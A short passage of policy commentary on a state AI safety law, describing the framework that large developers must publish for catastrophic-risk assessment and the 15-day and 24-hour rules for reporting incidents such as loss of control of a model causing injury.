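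The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what they do in response, and how the results affect their release decisions. It doesn't restrict the development of dangerous models. The framework requirement partly meets Bostrom's condition that risk assessment should lead to some other measure, although the developer chooses the measures.

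The rules for reporting incidents are wider. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that loss of control of a model has killed or injured someone, whether or not anybody could have foreseen it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. A surprising loss of control that injures one person must therefore be reported, even though the developer may have had no duty to assess that hazard beforehand.
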